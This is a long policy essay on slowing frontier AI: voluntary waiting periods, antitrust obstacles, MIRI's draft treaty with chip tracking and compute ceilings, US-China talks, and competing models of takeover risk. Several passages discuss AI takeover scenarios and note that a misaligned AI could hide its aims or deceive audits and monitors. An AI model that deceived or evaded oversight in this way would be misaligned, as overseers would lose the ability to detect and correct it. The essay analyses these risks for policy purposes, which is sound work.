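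Le Pogam makes a harsher charge, that established companies want rules only they can afford. This has some merit for audits and paperwork, but less for the waiting period. The leader would have to wait after every major advance, while companies catching up rarely would, so the rule should help challengers, and Anthropic would be among the companies it held back most.

A shared slowdown also requires the other leading companies to take part. Hassabis supported Amodei's first essay, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This is weak evidence that Google refused to slow down, since Anthropic also released new models in November before pausing further releases. Still, nothing obliges Google to delay its next training run because Anthropic has delayed one, and Google might gain six weeks by continuing.

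Antitrust law makes a direct agreement to slow down risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between competitors to produce less is a classic violation. Safety is not a reliable defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering done at low prices.

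Anthropic can lawfully delay its own model, and OpenAI can publish its own scores. But if OpenAI promised to stop at a score of 0.70 provided that Anthropic did the same, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output. The companies could defend it as a common safety standard, but their lawyers could not be sure of winning, which is why the antitrust waiver before the House matters. Competitors are, however, allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them.

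### Preparing for a law or putting it off

Defenders of voluntary steps can point to practices that spread. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI copied the promise, and Amodei says the White House Accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. The 14-day wait could be useful in the same way. If Anthropic stays competitive while observing it, other companies will find it harder to tell Congress that a waiting period is unworkable, and Congress will have a working example to improve on.

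The opposite danger is that legislators treat the voluntary steps as a solution. When voters ask what the government has done, a politician can cite an accord with outside auditors and a board committee. In Kingdon's account, a policy window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem. Companies could easily encourage that feeling, then relax their promises once attention faded. Anthropic's February change shows how easily a company can rewrite its own rules.

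Biology offers a precedent for both arguments. In 1974 leading scientists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Other researchers respected it, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that built on the scientists' work. The guidelines were compulsory only for research the institutes funded. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills to extend them to private companies but passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against the bills and the dangers had begun to look smaller than feared.

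Amodei says he will prioritize lobbying for a law, and the new Congress meets in January. By then Anthropic will have to decide whether to start the training run it postponed.

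## An enforced international halt

Amodei's proposed law would bind American companies, while export controls limited the chips available to their Chinese rivals. An international halt would put both countries under the same limits. The most detailed plan for one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

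They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that would grow to include nearly every other state, with sanctions for those that refuse to join. The two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would check compliance.

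### Chips, training runs and research

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to make, so the draft begins with them. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and place it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

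Companies would still own their chips. The largest data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger centre and use it remotely. Each country would give the inspectorate a register of its chips, update it every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

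Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the memory they need. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

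The draft then limits what people may do with the chips. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal unless the inspectorate made an exception for something like medical technology or self-driving cars.

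That ceiling is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53. Acme's secret model, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, would be 500 times the ceiling. If Acme had finished the model before the agreement began, the company could keep running it but could not add more than 10²³ operations of training or use the model to design a successor.

Inspectors could tell permitted use from forbidden training partly by checking how fast the chips can exchange data. With current methods, chips that are training a model must exchange data much faster than chips that are running a finished one. Chips connected by slow cables can therefore answer users' questions but cannot train anything large. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell what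 the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

Limits on chips and training would not work for long without limits on research. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and training it would no longer exceed the limit. To give the same protection, the 16-chip limit would also have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would need to consider home computers.

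The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods of spreading a training run over many small sites. Scientists could continue to work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, as long as the work did not advance general abilities. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. They concede that a handful of people pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice, and that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

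### The staged route and the admitted costs

According to the draft, the political will for all this does not yet exist. It proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control has usually developed. Chip declarations could also be staged. Countries might declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give anyone with a smaller cluster time to hide it.

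The halt could last for decades. The conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Until then, members could respond to a forbidden project with diplomacy, then sanctions, then other means of disrupting it, possibly including force.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI abilities and the American lead, create some openings for authoritarian government, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They still think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

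They also said in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". The draft mostly polices training, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. Anthropic now takes that possibility seriously enough to test a 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next one. Inspectors enforcing an agreement signed in 2027 would probably have to check what finished models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The authors call such controls more invasive and do not know how hard they would be to implement.

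### Plan A and the conditional bans

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit known for a 2025 scenario in which AI development ends badly, proposed a less complete halt in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan depends on the two governments reaching an agreement by 2029.

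Under the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first publicly declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, probably enforced through checks that chips are running only finished models. After long negotiations, development resumes under tight limits, then pauses again in the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts.

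MIRI's draft would hold AI near its 2025 level, whereas Plan A would let it transform the economy first. In Plan A's scenario, output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and governments use tradable limits on computing power to hold growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a citizens' dividend supports everyone else. The project's team accepts far more danger in exchange for this transformation. They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

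*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness about how companies train AI, but objects that it has no procedures for making decisions, even though it explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing power. It is unclear what would happen if American officials judged a new model safe and Chinese officials did not. Under MIRI's draft, a medium-sized training run would not go ahead if officials disagreed in this way.

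Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the United States as if an alarmed president could simply give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and courts hear property claims. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so the new Democratic majority could not approve one without Republican votes.

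Lord Hunt, a British peer, wants a moratorium on superintelligence research, and Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, wants states to prohibit superintelligence now. Neither first settles how to enforce a ban. Bans of this kind are conditional, and the best-known condition comes from a statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. It would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build and control it safely, and until the public clearly wanted it. A politician can endorse that in a sentence, which is an advantage over a draft treaty with an annex on chip definitions. But somebody would still have to decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and a national parliament that passed such a ban would still need a way to check whether other countries were keeping one.

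### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China are talking about AI, but they are far from agreeing to a halt. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls stayed out of the talks. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the governments had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September, although Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

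After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, match almost word for word, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

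Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not launch major military actions by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because superintelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would start.

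By early December, the two governments had announced a plan for an incident channel, an unwritten understanding about armed forces and an intention to reach a further agreement, none of which limits how either country trains AI models.

Even the incident channel would first require each government to set up a domestic system obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents warranted using the channel, he said. In the United States, state laws like SB 53 impose such duties but no federal law does, so if OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the US government might learn of it from the Chinese government.

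Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a halt. Xi told Trump that the two countries should cooperate to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But he also thinks American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump's position is unclear. He declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence,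 but Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Supporters of a future halt seldom discuss how chip controls complicate it. The controls leave fewer advanced chips in China for inspectors to count, but they also push China to make its own. Bessent attributes weak Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 to China's efforts to build a domestic supply, though he thinks China is many years behind. A Chinese chip industry that needed nothing from TSMC or ASML would remove the bottleneck that makes MIRI's production checks feasible.

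Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up. Guo Shan of Hutong Research says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump has had less room to deliver on promises since the midterms. But Trump went from ridiculing guardrails to announcing joint ones within two months. He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Naming officials to draft the guardrails and setting them a deadline would be better evidence of intent than another friendly statement.

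### What inspectors could check today

If both governments wanted a halt, the difficulty of verifying it would depend mainly on how many chips a violator needed. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful low-precision operations a second, and calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the ceiling. The table extends their calculation to larger clusters and adds their view of how easily governments could find each one.

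| Hidden chips (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Low |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Fairly low |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Good |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very good, from its size and power use |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the ceiling in less than two weeks, and governments might not find it. But a model just above the ceiling would be about as capable as those of 2024 or 2025, unless its developers also had better methods. Training a model on the scale of the current frontier within a few months would take around 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies could probably locate. Governments therefore already seem able to catch a secret attempt to train a new frontier model, as long as the research ban also holds.

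Locating chips is easier than verifying what they are used for. Software that monitors chips remotely probably has flaws that the chips' owner could exploit, so inspectors would have to be on site. Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developing on-chip mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a government would take two to five years. Until those exist, both countries would have to admit each other's inspectors to their most valuable data centres. For military and intelligence sites, the draft agreement allows less physical access by foreign inspectors and more automated checks. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government with a secret project would naturally put it at one of these sites.

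### The nuclear comparison

MIRI's draft borrows heavily from nuclear arms control, and some of the borrowing works better than the rest.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips from a few companies | Yes, for now |
| Inspectors at civilian sites | The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 facilities | Inspectors would monitor data centres | Yes |
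| Numerical limits | A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons | Training runs would stop at 10²⁴ operations | Yes |
| Amount a cheat needs | Physics sets a minimum | Falls about threefold a year if research continues | No |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | A thief can copy a model at almost no cost | No |
| Signs of cheating | Explosions shake the ground | Training can resemble other computing from outside | Only partly |
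| Cost of abstaining | A country can have nuclear power without bombs | A country gives up its most valuable new industry's next products | No |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has worked well by most standards. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s. Still, India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and tested a bomb. The world has so far survived these four failures because a state with nuclear weapons can choose not to use them. If MIRI is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, a halt that failed four times would be worthless. If a superintelligence can be controlled, one failure would matter less for human survival but could give the violator enormous power.

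Arms control has also been slow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 150-kiloton limit in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990, largely because they could not agree on how to verify it. Governments can agree faster after a scare. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but it left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. A hurried agreement on AI might similarly cover the largest data centres and leave out research and small clusters.

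### The case against a halt

The plainest objection to a halt is that people would die waiting for cures that superintelligence might bring. Suppose it would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A 20-year halt would then mean 400 million preventable deaths, equal to about 5% of the people now alive. Someone who cares only about people now alive should accept the halt only if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than about five percentage points, and should reject it if they think the chance is smaller than that to begin with. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the halt for a much smaller reduction.

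Supporters reply that people could keep using existing AI and build specialised tools for medicine. The AI Futures Project thinks that even if AI were frozen at its present level, it would change society over 20 years as much as the internet did. These uses would reduce the loss but not remove it. The draft permits medical research only where it does not advance general abilities, and the cures people hope for may depend on those abilities.

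A halt would also concentrate power. Two governments, one of them a one-party state, would decide what computing the rest of the world may do and keep lists of scientists and their work. Officials could later use the same tools against dissidents or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues partly accept this objection but think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared control as safeguards. Their reply is weaker if their central claim is right and nobody can control a superintelligence, because its makers would then gain no lasting power from it.

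*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends Plan A against a similar complaint. It argues that consumer hardware would need restrictions only if its production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level. Governments could then cap production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them. This would be far less intrusive than a camera in every home, though the post concedes that the rules might eventually reach ordinary computers.

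Secret projects are a worse problem for a complete halt than for a slowdown. When everyone else has stopped, a hidden laboratory has decades to get past the existing frontier. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives this as one of two main arguments against a permanent pause. Under Plan A the open projects keep advancing, so a covert one with smuggled chips could not keep up. MIRI's researchers would rely on inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find secret projects, and states could offer whistleblowers money and asylum. A large project needs a lot of electricity and many engineers, and one disillusioned engineer could expose it. A small project with a new idea could be harder to detect because it might not need many engineers or much electricity.

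The other argument is that the pause would collapse and the race would resume, possibly under worse conditions. Companies might then make several years of progress at once. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a five-year halt, then on the first day afterwards a developer could use 32 times as much computing power as before, along with every idea researchers had thought of but not tried. Safety teams would have no time to learn from the models in between. To limit this jump, the draft would let the Executive Council cap how many chips factories make each year, and its research ban would hold back new methods.

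Those same limits strengthen wolajacy's fear that development would never restart. After 20 years of capped chip production and research bans, the factories would be smaller, the specialists would have retired, and few investors would trust that permission to resume would last. The limits meant to prevent a sudden jump when the halt ends therefore also make it harder to end. The draft treats restarting too late as a much smaller mistake than restarting too early, so this difficulty is probably acceptable under its reasoning. It is not acceptable to someone who thinks that never building superintelligence would be as bad as extinction.

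They do say the halt should end once AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and their conditions give some idea of when that would be. But they leave the details open, and any government that prefers the halt could use a requirement such as an established consensus to argue that the time has not come.

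## How much danger partial measures remove

With no international halt in sight, people who fear an AI catastrophe have to decide how much effort to put into weaker measures that could pass sooner. The right amount depends on how much these measures would reduce the danger, and even people who consider the danger grave disagree about this.

In a gradual model, each precaution removes some of the remaining risk. Suppose takeover risk, the probability that AI systems seize power from humans against their will, starts at 45%, and each precaution removes 3% of whatever is left. The first precaution lowers the risk by only 1.35 points, but ten bring it down to about 33%, and forty to about 13%.

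In an all-or-nothing model, only a worldwide halt to development can keep somebody from eventually building a superintelligence that nobody can control. Precautions that slow some developers delay the catastrophe but don't make it less likely, even if forty of them are adopted.

### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has quantified the gradual model. He sorts possible futures into plans by how hard companies and governments try to prevent an AI takeover.

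| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| D | Perhaps ten people inside each company | They add what safety measures they can while the companies race |
| C | The leaders of the company in front | They spend most of a lead of one to 12 months on safety |
| B | The US government | It sabotages Chinese AI development |
| A | The American and Chinese governments | They enforce an agreement to slow down |

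Plan D is roughly today's world. According to Timewell's summary, *AI 2040 forecast explained*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* uses the same labels and adds Plan S, an indefinite halt.

Greenblatt first put takeover risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies policymakers about AI. Switching from D to A would therefore remove about 84% of the risk. His later estimates for *AI 2040* kept Plan D at 45% but raised Plan A to about 19%, so the same switch would remove only about 58%. Even this smaller reduction requires governments to carry out Plan A almost ideally.

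These are one researcher's judgements. Greenblatt has a good forecasting record. He came second out of 413 entrants in forecasting AI progress in 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. But nobody has ever seen a Plan A succeed or fail, so he can't check his estimate for it the way he can check predictions about next year's AI models. That estimate nearly tripled between the two versions, which suggests it is quite uncertain.

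Political will lowers the risk mainly by providing more time, and Plan C shows how a company might use that time. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of the plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. The leading company would keep improving its AI systems until they could do nearly all AI research, including safety research. It would then stop and use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy before letting them develop their successors. Stopping earlier would leave more time for safety research but weaker AI assistants to do it.

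The draft says that AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome of Plan C. That seems more pessimistic than the 45% estimate for Plan D, even though C should be safer, but takeover could be the most likely of several outcomes with a probability below 50%. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to behave much less sensibly in practice. They think companies will probably keep scaling up until people are too slow to follow what the AI systems are doing, and so hand over control without deciding to.

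Plan C also covers a government that regulates its own companies as strictly as it can without losing to China. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of AI would be a step toward this. In the gradual model, a country gains something even if it moves only part of the way from Plan D to Plan C. *The current bottleneck* makes the same claim about the whole range of plans.

AI companies have plenty of room to improve their safety practices. The essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as saying that safety researchers now have a list of about 40 precautions, none of which seems very hard, that would probably deal with much of the misalignment problem. He has become much more pessimistic about how many of them companies will adopt. SaferAI, an organisation that grades companies' risk management, gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied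 every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. The gap shows how much companies could improve without any new research, although a higher score does not translate directly into a lower risk of takeover.

### A worldwide stop or nothing

Yudkowsky argues for the all-or-nothing model in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Blocking one coal-fired power station keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air and leaves the world slightly cooler than it would otherwise be. He thinks AI is different because a single uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would kill people everywhere. If governments shut down 5% of AI research, he argues, they would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths.

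He also thinks the AI industry can replace almost anything it loses. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers would go to other companies. No single researcher holds the crucial secret, so if one dropped out, another would make a comparable discovery a few months later. Customers also want more chips than Nvidia can make, so when one company stops buying, others take its share.

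Yudkowsky's example of this weakness is a proposed national ban on new American data centres until the country had sensible AI regulations. The proposal resembles the moratorium Sanders drafted in March. When people behind it asked for his opinion, Yudkowsky told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data centre abroad. By his account, they later added a clause to stop exports of AI chips to any country without similar regulations.

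To illustrate the clause's effect with invented numbers, suppose factories make 10 million AI chips a year, of which American data centres would buy 6 million and foreign ones 4 million. Under the original ban, American data centres buy none, but foreign ones buy 5 million of those 6 million chips in addition to their own 4 million, so the number of new chips in use worldwide falls by only 10%. With the export clause, none of those 9 million chips can go to a country without similar rules, so a foreign government would have to regulate its own data centres to get any.

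Yudkowsky's objection to the original ban seems right, but the remedy was a better partial measure. One country's law could limit AI development in much of the world as long as other countries depended on its chips. This effect would weaken as China learned to make its own chips.

Slowing American research could also affect other countries more than the replacement argument implies. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks Chinese developers make much of their progress by building on American work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If so, a law that slowed American companies would slow Chinese ones too, though probably by less.

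A delay can reduce the risk as well, if people use the time. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence and a 5% chance that governments agree on a stop that works. Whichever happens first settles the outcome, so the chance of catastrophe is 20 in 25, or 80%. A law that halves the yearly danger to 10% lowers this to 10 in 15, or 67%. If governments can never agree, catastrophe is certain either way, and the law only lengthens the average wait from five years to ten.

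Yudkowsky campaigns for a treaty, so he presumably thinks there is some chance of one. By this calculation, a measure that slowed AI everywhere would lower the risk, even if only a stop could remove it. His argument is therefore much stronger against measures that only move AI research to another company or country than against measures that slow it everywhere.

Some people don't think even Plan A would be enough. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, one commenter wrote that regulating research while letting it continue would barely lower the risk of extinction. The commenter put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the leading companies carry on roughly as they have. This estimate assumes that researchers will find a far more efficient way for machines to learn that works on modest hardware, so the commenter also wants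 to restrict the spread of research findings. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A also tries to slow the development of better methods.

### Karnofsky's playbook

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stops growing. He doubts that humanity is bound to fail unless it does something extraordinary. Founding a company requires a plan, he argues, because it won't happen if nobody does anything. For AI risk, he prefers a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little if they go fairly well and a lot if they go very well, even when people neglect the others.

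Karnofsky's playbook has four parts: alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a careful company close to the frontier, and protection against model theft. He discloses an interest in the third, since his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president.

He explains how a weak standard could still be useful. Suppose several leading companies make a promise about any model that seems able to copy itself and survive without human help. They will not release it or build a much larger one until outsiders have tested their security and they have publicly explained why they think the model is aligned. The promise is voluntary and full of loopholes, but a company that refuses to make it may have more trouble attracting staff and customers, and one that breaks it risks bad publicity. This makes it harder to release a model that nobody can show to be safe, which gives companies more reason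 to invest in alignment.

In his most hopeful version, auditors and test designers gain experience under the voluntary standard, and a government that later decides to regulate AI hires them and copies their rules. The United States might then impose the rules on other countries through threats of sanctions or even cyberattacks, without waiting for a treaty.

Events have partly supported Karnofsky's view. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that leading companies had already begun to write voluntarily. But Anthropic dropped the strictest voluntary promise, its pledge to stop development, in February 2026, before any law required it. It did so partly because of a problem that Karnofsky calls a serious risk, which is that a standard may slow cautious companies while careless ones overtake them.

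There is also a mathematical reason to prefer several independent measures. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to work. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the plan would have only a 43% chance of working. If each of Karnofsky's four measures had an independent 20% chance of preventing a takeover by itself, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would prevent it.

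The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the measures are independent. Audits, incident reports and monitoring all depend on somebody noticing that a model is misbehaving. A model good enough at deception could defeat all three at once. If Karnofsky's measures always succeeded or failed together, four of them would prevent a takeover 20% of the time, the same as one.

The dispute between the two models is partly technical. Karnofsky thinks aligning the first AI systems of roughly human ability could be easy or extremely hard. If it is easy, modest precautions might be enough, and those systems could help align later ones. Yudkowsky expects methods that work on weaker systems to fail on a superintelligence, with no chance to try again. Kokotajlo explains that engineers might get no warning, because a misaligned AI that understood its situation could hide its aims until it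 no longer needed to.

### If the risk is small

Other people think the danger is too small to justify much action. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that early laws will lock in bad rules. He also considers the US government too incompetent and self-serving for anything beyond light regulation. This account of his view comes from *The current bottleneck*, which disagrees with him and attributes the disagreement mainly to his low estimate of the risk.

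The estimate of takeover risk greatly affects how long a measure can justifiably delay useful AI. Suppose a takeover would kill all of the world's 8 billion people, and keep the earlier assumption that superintelligence would prevent 20 million deaths a year. A law that lowers takeover risk from 45% to 44% then saves 80 million lives on average, which would justify delaying superintelligence by up to four years. If the risk were 0.45% and the law removed the same share of it, the law would save 800,000 lives on average and justify a delay of up to 15 days, about the length of one of Anthropic's 14-day waits. If the risk were 0.0045%, the law would justify a delay of up to three and a half hours.

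This argument suits people who expect superintelligence soon and think it will be easy to control. People who doubt it is coming at all can't object that a law would delay the cures it might bring. They have to object instead to paperwork, slower products and rules that stay in force after they stop being useful.

Some supporters of strong measures concede some points to the doubters. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but he says anyone who disagrees should oppose Plan A and say so plainly. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defends the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), but says he is wrong about everything if AI is only going to produce a few clever innovations in the 2040s. He also thinks delay could eventually make the world more dangerous, because while governments wait for safer AI, people remain exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and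 other dangers that AI might help prevent.

### A sure law or a better chance of a treaty

Suppose a campaign group can afford only one project. It can get a modest law passed that is certain to cut takeover risk by one percentage point, or it can campaign for a treaty and raise the chance of Plan A from 5% to 10%. Without a treaty, the world stays in Plan D.

On Greenblatt's first estimates, the treaty campaign lowers total risk from 43.1% (95% × 45% + 5% × 7%) to 41.2% (90% × 45% + 10% × 7%). This reduction of 1.9 percentage points is nearly twice the reduction from the law. On his revised estimate for Plan A, the campaign lowers risk by 1.3 points, which is still more than the law does.

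But campaigns can backfire. *The current bottleneck* mentions researcher Richard Ngo's argument that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can encourage people to race or to found new AI companies, as happened with OpenAI. Suppose a backlash would leave the chance of Plan A at 5% and make politicians abandon other precautions, adding three points of risk. The table shows how many points of risk the treaty campaign would remove on average; the law would remove 1.0.

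| Chance of backlash | First estimate for Plan A (7%) | Revised estimate (19%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.0 |

On the first estimates, the law becomes the better choice once the chance of backlash exceeds 18%. On the revised ones, 7% is enough.

Even without any backlash, the campaign must also raise the chance of Plan A by at least 2.6 percentage points on the first estimates, or 3.8 on the revised ones, to do as much good as the law. That is hard when the AI Futures Project itself puts the chance of something like Plan A at only 5–20%.

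An agreement might not last, either. Alexander points out that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons broke down in 2023 over tensions about Ukraine and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran survived barely two years. In the comments on Mowshowitz's article, a member of the *AI 2040* team gave about a 50% chance that the Plan A deal would dissolve or become much weaker by 2040. Greenblatt's 19% estimate may already include this possibility. If it doesn't, and if every broken deal returns the risk to Plan D's 45%, the average risk under Plan A is 32%. Even with no backlash, the campaign is then worth only 0.65 points, which is less than the law.

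The answer changes in the all-or-nothing model. Suppose takeover risk is 95% without a worldwide stop and 15% with one, and the same campaign raises the chance of a stop from 1% to 2%. The campaign then cuts the risk by 0.8 percentage points, while the law doesn't reduce it at all. A backlash against other precautions wouldn't raise the risk, because those precautions weren't reducing it, so the campaign can do harm only by making a stop less likely. Even if a backlash would eliminate the original 1% chance of a stop, campaigning is still the better choice unless a backlash is more likely than not.

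Most people will be unsure which model is right. If the chance of backlash is 20%, a person using Greenblatt's first estimates would need to be at least 86% confident in the gradual model to choose the law. With his revised estimates, 46% would be enough. His change of mind about Plan A could therefore reverse the decision of someone who is 60% confident in the gradual model. A modest change in the expected chance of backlash could also reverse it.

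### Stepping stones and substitutes

These calculations treat the law and the treaty as unrelated, but passing the law could change the treaty's chances. On Greenblatt's first estimates, the law's one-point reduction in risk equals the effect of a 2.6-point increase in the probability of Plan A. The law would therefore do no good overall if it satisfied politicians and lowered that probability from 5% to 2.4%, but it would do twice as much good as calculated if it prepared the way for a treaty and raised the probability to 7.6%.

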